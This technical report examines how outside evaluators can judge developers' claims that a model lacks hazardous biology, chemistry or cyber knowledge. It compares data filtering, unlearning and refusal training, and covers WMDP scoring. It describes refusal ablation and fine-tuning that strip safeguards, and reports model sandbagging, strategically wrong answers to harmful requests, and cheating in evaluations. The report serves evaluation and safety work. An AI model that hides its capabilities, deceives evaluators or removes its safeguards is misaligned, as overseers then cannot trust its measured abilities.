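# What outside evaluators can conclude about missing hazardous knowledge from queries, fine-tuning and model weights

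## Three reasons a model may not give hazardous information

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from a very large collection of documents. Some of those documents cover weapons-related subjects, such as laboratory work on dangerous viruses, the synthesis of toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computer networks. Some developers now say that they have kept such knowledge out of a model or removed it afterwards. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a university group, usually did not see the training and has to infer what was done from the finished model.

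Suppose an evaluator asks three models how to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals, and none of them gives a usable answer. The first model's developer *filtered* the training data, deleting papers on the subject, so the model had little chance to learn it. The second model's developer trained it on everything, then trained it further to try to make it *unlearn* the subject. The third model still has the knowledge, but its developer trained it to *refuse* such requests. The evaluator may see much the same text from all three. An apology suggests the third case, but it is consistent with the other two, because developers can also train filtered or unlearned models to refuse.

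### How developers produce each state

Filtering removes documents from the training data before a model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one method in detail. The team used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, then searched all the training data for those terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms and passed the rest to a classifier, a small model that only scores text. They then dropped any document that scored above a set threshold. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word search caught, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

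Filters remove some harmless papers that mention pathogens, and they can miss documents that discuss a dangerous subject in unusual words or in a language the list does not cover. A filtered model was therefore unlikely to learn the subject, but it could have.

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a method called CUT that works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They compared the activations a model produces when the prompt calls it a novice at, say, bioterrorism with those it produces when the prompt calls it an expert. The difference between the two gives a direction inside the network that stands for not knowing the subject. Training then minimises

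L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from a target shifted in the novice direction. L_retain measures how far the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text have moved from those of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two.

Models treated this way score close to guessing on hazardous biology questions, but it is less clear whether the training has removed anything. Li and colleagues tried to read the right answers out of the activations with simple classifiers, mostly failed, and took this as a sign that CUT does more than hide the information. They also conceded that, in models with open weights, CUT does not prevent relearning, the recovery of a lost ability through further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that existing unlearning methods suppress abilities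 and that a few steps of further training bring them back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) presents a similar view as a conjecture, describing an "illusion of forgetting" in which the outputs change while the internal representations keep the knowledge. An evaluator who suspects unlearning is mostly looking for this *residual knowledge*, which stays in the weights without showing in the answers.

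A model may have been trained to refuse certain requests. Lee and colleagues note that this training discourages the use of an ability on common inputs but leaves the ability intact. Many developers also use separate classifiers to stop dangerous requests before they reach the model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. These filters don't change what the weights contain, and a developer can switch them off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the hacking ability of several models. They tested the closed American models with these outside safeguards disabled to measure the most the models could do (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). With the safeguards on, they would have measured the combined performance of the model and its filters.

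### Other explanations for a wrong answer

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being too weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached 50% on a standard test of sensitive biology, so it still got about half the questions wrong. An evaluator who had only that model and didn't know how it was trained might easily have attributed its mistakes to data filtering.

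A model may also fail to give hazardous information because the evaluator asked badly. *Elicitation* means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, for example by rewording the question, supplying worked examples or giving the model room to reason. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators who can only send prompts cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so their results depend on which techniques they happen to use. They add that a safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before every conversation, can cause a failure that looks like inability.

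The model may also underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *sandbagging* for a model concealing its true capabilities, and notes that developers can cause this by mistake, for instance through shallow unlearning that fails to remove the ability. Sandbagging therefore doesn't require a scheming model or a dishonest company, and it isn't sharply distinct from poor unlearning.

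Multiple-choice tests can expose crude underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a principle from clinical tests for faked memory loss: a person who does not know the answers scores at chance, so one who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A score near chance, however, does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. When told to do badly, the small models in that study tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option, which can produce a near-chance score even when a model knows the answers.

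The last alternative is the hardest to classify. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. If the older model refuses to discuss a subject or has unlearned it, the new model's training data will contain little about it. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one and found that it learned the wanted behaviour but not the hidden ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could similarly explain the weak hacking scores of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, if it was trained on answers from another company's safeguarded model. That is a journalist's hypothesis, and the two government institutes gave no cause for the scores. A model trained this way really would lack the knowledge, even though nobody had deliberately filtered the subject out of its training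 data.

### Why the reason matters

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor all use, block requests, suspend accounts and patch weaknesses once somebody finds them. Refusals may then be enough, at least if users cannot retrain the model.

Releasing a model's weights publicly removes all of this. Anyone can download the model, run it without the outside filters and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the filtering project, points out that users can train refusals away. It contrasts refusals with missing knowledge, noting that someone who wants to build a bomb gains little from a model that answers every question but never learned how bombs are made. Theft of the weights turns a hosted model into an open one. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune, meaning train further on data they choose, falls between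 the two.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering offers greater resistance. But EleutherAI does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data. Filtered models can also use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues pasted in the relevant abstract, their filtered models answered well. The researchers remark that a person who can find such text could just read it. So finding that a model's weights lack some knowledge does not establish what the model can do with a search engine.

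### Three kinds of access

How well an evaluator can tell these explanations apart depends on the access the developer gives. With *query-only access*, also called black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to run test sets, write trick prompts by hand and use software to search for wordings that get past a refusal. Developers can make this access more useful by offering a version without refusal training, disabling the outside filters or showing the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues still count all of these as black-box access, although testing a version without refusal training largely rules out refusal as the explanation.

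With *fine-tuning access*, the evaluator can train the model further on chosen data through the developer's interface and then query the result, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator can use this to remove refusals or to see how quickly a missing ability returns. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning to search for dormant abilities, because training on a small number of examples sometimes reverses developers' attempts to remove harmful ones.

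*Weight access*, or white-box access, lets the evaluator read and change the model's parameters and internal activations. The evaluator can train simple classifiers to look for facts in the activations, change the activations directly to force an answer, and retrain the model by any method. Evaluators can do this without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe running such tests through remote interfaces or in secure rooms on the developer's premises.

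Papers classify fine-tuning access differently. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access and Charnock and colleagues mostly under an intermediate "grey-box" level, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it with training data, logs and documentation as "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator who reads that a test used grey-box access should therefore find out what the testers could do. Unlike tests on the model, records of the training data are evidence about how the model was made, but outsiders rarely see them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often get only query access, at the developer's discretion.

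### WMDP-Bio, a harmless stand-in

A public test on how to build a biological weapon would help people build one, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of hazardous knowledge. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and cost over $200,000 to develop. Specialists wrote the questions and flagged any they thought sensitive, two other experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

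The biology part, *WMDP-Bio*, has 1,520 questions in the version Li and colleagues describe, while EleutherAI reports about 1,200. The questions cover six topics, including dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and the use of viruses to carry genes into cells. A typical question asks which viral carrier works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapists also need to know. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

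To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two models and one unlearning method. The benchmark also measures only factual knowledge. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, and they warn that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the steps together.

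The benchmark's multiple-choice format also gives away some answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. They made two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the alternatives.

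### Presence is easier to show than absence

If a model writes out a correct and specific answer that was not in the prompt and that it could not have looked up, that one answer shows it has the knowledge, whatever the developer has said about filtering. A single correct answer on a four-option test means little, because a guesser gets one in four right, but a high total score is better evidence. On 1,520 questions, a pure guesser would score between about 23% and 27% nineteen times in twenty. Luck does not explain a score far above that range, and once the evaluator has ruled out tricks like picking the longest option, knowledge is the likely explanation.

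Even many failures cannot prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from a large pool and the model fails on every one. At 95% confidence, the true success rate on that pool could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker can send far more than 300 prompts. The figure also applies only to prompts like those in the pool, not to cleverer wording, a different language or a model that somebody has briefly retrained. Casper and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system, and that black-box methods "can only show the existence of failures", by which they mean harmful outputs.

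Fine-tuning and access to the weights allow a more powerful search for hazardous knowledge, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that the knowledge is missing, but it isn't proof. O'Brien and colleagues had full control of their models, filtered the training data themselves, and attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They still wrote that such tests "can only offer a lower bound" on the worst a model might do, and that other attacks would probably get more out of the same models.

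## Stating the claim and choosing a comparison model

When a developer says that a model lacks some hazardous knowledge, the evaluator first has to find out what the developer means. The developer may mean that the knowledge is absent from the weights now, that it filtered the training data, or that restoring the knowledge would take a lot of data and computing. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, and each takes different evidence to check. The thresholds in the sample wordings below are invented.

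### Three claims in one sentence

The *claim about the weights* is that the model does not now contain the knowledge. To be testable, the claim must specify a test, a level of evaluator effort and a maximum score: "With refusals removed and the evaluator's best prompts, the model scores below 35% on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options." The maximum should be somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, because a model that knows ordinary biology can work out some of the answers.

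The *claim about history* is that the knowledge is missing because the developer filtered the training data. It could read: "We ran this filter on every stage of training, including text written by other models, and it removed 4% of the documents." An evaluator cannot confirm that percentage by questioning the model and needs records, but the public ones give little detail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that model cards, the fact sheets developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering used.

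A developer can accurately describe how a model was trained and still be wrong about what knowledge its weights contain. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering the training data greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks, but also a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A developer can also be right about what the weights contain but wrong about the training, for instance with distilled models.

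The *claim about resources* is that restoring the knowledge takes at least a certain amount of data and computing. One example is "An attacker with 10 million words of relevant text and 1,000 hours on one AI chip, using any of the training methods listed here, cannot raise the score above 50%." The claim must state these limits because, as Casper and colleagues write, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

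*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) expresses the loss from filtering as an "effective compute slowdown". This is the ratio of the computation used to train the filtered model to the estimated amount an unfiltered model would need to predict text on the filtered subject equally well. In the largest models tested, removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) produced a slowdown of over 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. These figures describe training from scratch. Fine-tuning a finished model on a few well-chosen papers could take far less computation, and a capable model that has never read about a subject may still learn it quickly, so even good evidence about the weights doesn't establish how hard it would be to add the knowledge.

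### Why a low score means little alone

A score of 55% on WMDP-Bio is ordinary for a very small model, but a large model with the same score would be missing some of the knowledge the benchmark tests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured about 55% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights and about 85% for one with 405 billion.

Hazardous-knowledge scores generally rise with a model's overall ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability, reports correlations with general ability of 87.5% for the biology part of WMDP, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The study prints these as negative numbers because it counts a high WMDP score as bad. To interpret a low score, an evaluator needs a comparison model to estimate what the tested model would have scored if nobody had kept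 the knowledge out.

The test conditions have to match as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, used the developer's prompt for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A careless set-up could cause a similar drop on a biology test, which could be mistaken for the effect of filtering. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the developer's reported scores on two benchmarks, and the same check would be sensible for the comparison model.

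### Which comparison to ask for

The best comparison is a model trained the same way but on unfiltered data. The next best are, in order, an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a version without refusal training, a score predicted from general ability, and other models of similar size. This ranking roughly reflects how many rival explanations each comparison rules out. In practice, evaluators often have to use whichever comparison is available.

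An *unfiltered twin* is a second model that the developer trains with the same design, computation and data, except that the hazardous documents stay in. O'Brien and colleagues trained such twins for *Deep Ignorance*, and Moonshot compared builds of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data. A twin controls for general ability and for nearly everything about the training. However, part of the performance gap between the two models may be lost knowledge of ordinary biology, because a filter also removes harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities* found a slight loss of this kind in biology, which is closely related to the filtered subject, and none in more distant subjects. The evaluator also usually has to trust the developer that the filter is the only difference.

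Training a full-size comparison model roughly doubles the cost of training, so a developer is more likely to offer a pair of small models. It is then unclear whether the result carries over to the large model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering became more effective as training computation grew. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one project's models and filters.

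A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If the developer claims to have unlearned a subject, the checkpoint from just before the unlearning is a nearly ideal comparison model, because the two models differ only by that step. If the later model also had months of other training, its greater general ability can offset part of the loss and make the removal look smaller than it was. For a filtering claim, earlier checkpoints are much weaker evidence, since they weren't trained on the hazardous documents either. They can still reveal leaks. If the score on hazardous knowledge jumps between two checkpoints while general scores barely change, the training data used between them probably included material on the subject.

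A *version without refusal training*, often called a helpful-only model, controls for refusals and little else. If it answers the hazardous questions well, the refusal-trained version has the knowledge too. If it also fails, the evaluator still can't tell whether the model was filtered or is just weak, because both versions share the same earlier training. Testers don't always use such a version, and CAISI left refusal training active in every model in its capability tests.

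### Removing refusals with the safety-gap toolkit

If the developer doesn't supply a helpful-only version, an evaluator with the weights can make one. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published software for this and tested it on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with safeguards and the same model without them.

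The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, such as a set of 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. The software records the model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and the difference gives a direction r inside the network that is associated with refusing. It then changes each weight matrix W to

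W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

which stops the network from writing anything along that direction.

The team measured knowledge and willingness separately. To measure knowledge, they used WMDP and counted as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability of being its first word, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused. To measure willingness in biology, they asked 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and had another language model judge whether each reply complied. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the effective dangerous capability.

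Removing refusals barely changed the Llama models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but it raised compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Only Llama-3.3-70B already complied much more often than the others with its safeguards in place. These models contained the knowledge, and their safety training mostly stopped them from providing it.

Accuracy is the relevant figure for a claim about missing knowledge, because multiplying it by the compliance rate can hide what a model knows. A model that knows 85% of the answers and complies 5% of the time scores about 0.04. A model that guesses at random and always complies scores 0.25, about six times as much, although it knows none of the answers. The product is meant as a rough measure of danger in use. Dombrowski and colleagues call it only a proxy, since the knowledge questions are harmless and a model may do worse on truly dangerous ones.

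A helpful-only version that evaluators make themselves can also be damaged. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this damage. An evaluator who asks for long written answers on virology could mistake this damage for missing knowledge. Refusal ablation is the better choice here because it left the quality of answers almost unchanged. It is also better if the developer may have used unlearning, because fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back, so a fine-tuned version no longer isolates the effect of refusals.

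### Predicting a score from general ability

Often an evaluator has no twin, no checkpoint and no permission to change the model. Size is a poor basis for choosing other models to compare it with. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to predict models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks, holding out one task at a time and the top fifth of scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, on a transformed scale. Two methods that first estimated abilities from the other tasks had errors of 1.47 and 1.16. Many developers also keep sizes secret, and the training methods of two equally large models may be years apart.

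General test scores are a better basis. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposed that a few underlying abilities, estimated from standard benchmarks, could predict performance on other tasks, even for models whose training details are secret. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied a similar idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They stretch percentage scores so that differences near 0 and 100 count for more, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and predict the score of model m on test t as

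overall average + strength of m + easiness of t + u_m · v_t

The last term multiplies two numbers for the model by two for the test, and accounts for some models doing relatively better on certain kinds of test.

When the researchers hid half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' results and five known scores for each new model, with a median error of 4.83 points. This second figure understates the error because it counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error. When judging one model on one test, the spread matters more than the median. The range that should contain the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide on average, or some 13 points either way.

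A simpler version of the method fits on one page. All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator collects 40 models whose developers are not known to have filtered or unlearned biology, and tests them with refusals removed. For each one she computes g, its average standing on five general tests, where 0 is the average model and 1 is one standard deviation better. WMDP-Bio scores can't usefully be compared on a straight line, since guessing already earns 25% and nobody can exceed 100%. She therefore converts each score s to

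z = ln[(s − 0.25) / (1 − s)]

a transformation Kearns uses in a slightly more general form. The best-fitting line through the 40 models is z = 0.6 + 0.5g.

The model under test has g = 1.2, so the line gives z = 1.2, which converts back to a predicted score of 83%. The model actually scores 54%, 29 points below the prediction.

To see whether 29 points is unusual, she leaves out each of the 40 models in turn, refits the line to the other 39 and predicts the missing model's score. Nine in ten predictions are within 13 points of the actual score, and the largest shortfall is 19, so the tested model's shortfall is larger than any of the 40. If it were an ordinary member of the same group, the chance of its having the largest shortfall of all 41 would be 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Had it scored 72%, the shortfall would have been 11 points, which is within the usual error, and she could have concluded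 nothing. This method would probably not detect a filter that lowers a model's score by ten points.

Several mistakes can create or hide a shortfall:

- If some of the 40 models were secretly filtered too, the line sits too low and the gap shrinks. Using other biology tests among the general ones has a similar effect, because the filter may have lowered those scores as well.
- If the developer trained the model on the public tests, its general scores are inflated and the prediction is too high. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private software test CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. The report does not give a cause.
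- If the model is unlike any of the others, the prediction may be wrong for harmless reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their method is unreliable for models without close peers.

A single general score makes the last problem worse, because models have strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned as a safety measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores on a July 2026 leaderboard, yet predictions from several factors beat predictions from one. The gain was modest and reversed with some prediction methods. CAISI fits separate ability scores for overall performance and for hacking. GLM-5.2 was level with a December 2025 American model overall, but with a February 2026 one on hacking.

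The evaluator can check whether the model is just weak in biology generally by repeating the prediction on a harmless neighbouring subject. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, follow a few common patterns, which gives some reason to expect this check to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the line for ordinary cell biology predicts 84% and the model scores 81%. Most of the 29-point gap is then specific to the hazardous material. If the model also scores 25 points below the prediction in cell biology, the developer may have filtered very broadly, or may just have trained it on little biology.

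## What queries alone can show

An evaluator who can only send text and read replies can often detect when a developer claims that a model lacks knowledge it is only refusing to share. It is much harder to learn from replies alone why a model that does answer performs badly.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first switches off anything that could supply answers from outside the weights, such as web search and document retrieval, because a correct answer found with these tools is no evidence of what the model learned in training. Tools also make cheating easier. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear capable when it has instead exploited the task or its environment. For example, a model that found the WMDP-Bio answers online would score highly whatever its training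 data contained.

Next, the evaluator removes the developer's outside filters, if the developer allows it. If the filters have to stay on, the evaluator should at least count blocked requests separately from wrong answers. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send, may leave evaluators who have only the commercial product with too few answers for statistically significant results. Li and colleagues used a standard software package to keep the prompt layout the same for every model.

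### Harmless questions beside dangerous requests

The evaluator then measures knowledge and willingness separately, as the safety-gap toolkit does, by asking the model harmless-looking factual questions and making openly dangerous requests on the same subject. A model that does well on the questions but refuses most of the requests has the knowledge and is withholding it.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured chemistry knowledge and willingness to help separately, in four models that are now long out of date. To measure knowledge, they used the roughly 400 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Chem, which the models almost never refused. To measure willingness, they had a language model rewrite these as open questions that sound like real requests for help with chemical weapons. They kept only the 39 that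 a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and used another automatic grader to judge whether each reply complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the factual questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. o1's results are those expected of a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it. If OpenAI had claimed that o1 lacked the chemistry in WMDP-Chem, this test would have refuted the claim without access to the weights.

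The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both complied with 10–15% of the 39 dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues suggest that, if 60% is the highest acceptable score, these two models might be safe even with open weights. The 60% threshold is only an illustration, and 45% is still far above guessing. The compliance rates are also imprecise, because they represent only four to six requests. Five out of 39 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 27%.

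A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has hazardous knowledge, because a model can also refuse questions it couldn't have answered. In the same study, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights refused 74% of the dangerous chemistry questions, yet it scored 22% on the multiple-choice version, no better than guessing.

Wrong answers to dangerous requests are just as ambiguous. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice, and that more capable models do this better. An automatic grader may count such a reply as compliance, while an expert who spots the errors may attribute them to missing knowledge. The factual questions measure knowledge better, partly because they are less likely to prompt such answers.

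Even a clear result like o1's refutes only the claim that the evaluator tested. A developer could have filtered out a few highly specific papers and kept all the background chemistry that WMDP-Chem covers. The model would then score well on the factual questions, refuse the dangerous ones, and still lack what was in those papers.

### Test shortcuts

WMDP-Bio scores overstate what most models know, only partly because picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large models the four options without the question, and the models still picked the right one 50–55% of the time. One of the three had a reported knowledge cutoff a few months before the benchmark came out, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score.

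All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 public questions correctly without seeing them. Removing those leaves the cleaned multiple-choice set of 868, which is only partly clean. The best of the three models got about 696 of the 1,273 right this way, so it would still get about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. The other two would score about 27% and 29%.

The fill-in set avoids the problem by hiding the options from the model and comparing the probability it gives each answer, adjusted for length. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, which left 1,076. The format requires answer probabilities, which many developers don't provide. An evaluator without them can pose the same items as open-ended questions and grade the written replies, though some replies may be graded wrongly.

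The format makes a large difference to the scores, which are percentages here:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Remaining 868 | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 |
| Strictest filter throughout | 40 | 49 | 35 | 24 |
| Lighter filter in the last training stage | 41 | 57 | 34 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 89 | 65 | 46 |

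Judged by the full test, the strictly filtered model appears to have a fair amount of knowledge of hazardous biology, but it scores at chance on the fill-in questions. Its intermediate score of 35% is close to what a model could get by guessing well from the options alone, although the three models tested on the options alone were much larger and may be better at spotting clues. A comparison model is even more necessary for interpreting a low fill-in score than a low multiple-choice score, because the fill-in format is hard for every model. Llama 3.1, which nobody claims lacks the knowledge, scores 26 points lower on the fill-in questions than on the full test.

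A filter could also lower scores by removing documents that contain multiple-choice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous material removed. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model scored lower because it lacked knowledge of the biology, not because the format was unfamiliar.

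### Questions the model does not answer

Unlearned models often give no usable answer, which the usual accuracy measure counts as a mistake. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) therefore report accuracy both over all questions and over only the questions the model answered. They tested two unlearning methods. LLMU trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable. RMU, from the WMDP project, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random target.

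A Llama 3 model treated with LLMU got 3.0% of WMDP-Bio right overall but 59.4% of the questions it answered. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it answered about one question in twenty, or some 60 questions. A guesser would get 25% of 60 questions right, give or take 11 points, so the model clearly had some knowledge left or was very good at using shortcuts. An evaluator who saw only the 3.0% might have concluded that the unlearning had worked very well. She might also have mistaken the score for deliberate underperformance, since it is far below chance, but that inference is valid only when the model answers every question.

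The same base model treated with RMU answered about 36% of the questions and got 29.6% of those right, hardly better than guessing. From these results, the model appears to lack the knowledge being tested.

*Few-shot* prompts, which put several solved examples before the real question, encourage a model to answer. In one test, Doshi and Stickland used a version of Llama 3 that they had made unlearn biology as a whole with LLMU. Five solved chemistry questions raised its biology score from 11.7% to 39.6%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose much less, from 57.2% to 64.3%, so most of the gain came from the model answering more questions, about 60% instead of about 20%. Evaluators should report both the overall score and the accuracy on answered questions for each prompt format. They should also report the best score across formats as well as the average, because a claim that knowledge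 is missing concerns the most the model can do.

The source of the examples matters because chemistry questions, for instance, cannot teach a model virology. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 solved questions held out from the biology test. These pose a harder challenge for the filtered model, but they might also show it what right answers on that test tend to look like.

### How much knowledge a chance-level score can hide

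Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. With four options, its expected accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

A pure guesser's score on n questions has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). For the 868 cleaned questions, this is about 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose the model scores exactly 25%, with 217 right answers. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its true accuracy is 1.645 standard errors higher, at 27.4%. Putting A = 0.274 into the formula gives k = 0.032. A model that scores exactly at chance may therefore still know the answers to about 3% of the questions, or roughly 28. Adding questions lowers this bound slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 9,000 questions, over twice as many as WMDP has across all three subjects.

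The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea, but ordinary biology knowledge can let a model rule out an option or two. Shortcuts distort the result more. The longest-option rule uses no biology, yet its 46% score gives a k of 28%. It is safer to treat k as an upper limit on how much of *this test* the model could know. k also counts all questions equally, though a few might matter much more than the rest.

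Open questions allow tighter limits because a lucky guess is very unlikely. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No successes on 868 open questions would put the success rate below about 0.35%, about a ninth of the 3% limit from multiple choice. With only 39 questions, as in the FAR.AI study, the limit is about 7.5%.

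This smaller number limits how often the model will write out the answer to an open question, whereas multiple choice measures whether it can recognise the answer. Refusals, garbled text and deliberate errors can all reduce the open-question score to zero without removing any knowledge. The rule also requires n separate questions. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 replies, but they cover only 30 facts.

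### Answer probabilities, visible reasoning and a helpful-only version

Some developers offer evaluators more than plain replies, though each extra has its own blind spot.

*Answer probabilities* show how likely the model was to produce each option, even when it refused to answer. Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. They note that the probabilities reduce random variation in results, but that outsiders can also use them to work out a model's size and design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

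Taking the most probable of the letters A to D as a model's answer gets past some refusals but not all. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) started with a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. They took a version unlearned with RMU, made another with NPO, a second unlearning method, and trained a third to prefer a refusal to the right answer on questions about the hazardous material. Scored by the most probable letter, the RMU version got 29.9%, the NPO version 29.5% and the refusing version 27.9%. An evaluator who saw only these scores would have had no reason to think that one of the three was only refusing.

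A high factual score combined with refusals shows that the knowledge is present, but a low factual score may reflect refusal rather than missing knowledge. Ordinary refusal training mostly doesn't affect answers to harmless-looking questions, which is why o1's answers revealed its knowledge. A developer who extends the training to questions like those in WMDP can lower the score to near chance.

Answer probabilities may reveal little about unlearned models that written answers don't. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared the two for eight unlearning methods in three model families and found that they agreed closely, so odd formatting generally wasn't obscuring a right answer. Li and colleagues caution that models may have knowledge that neither measure reveals.

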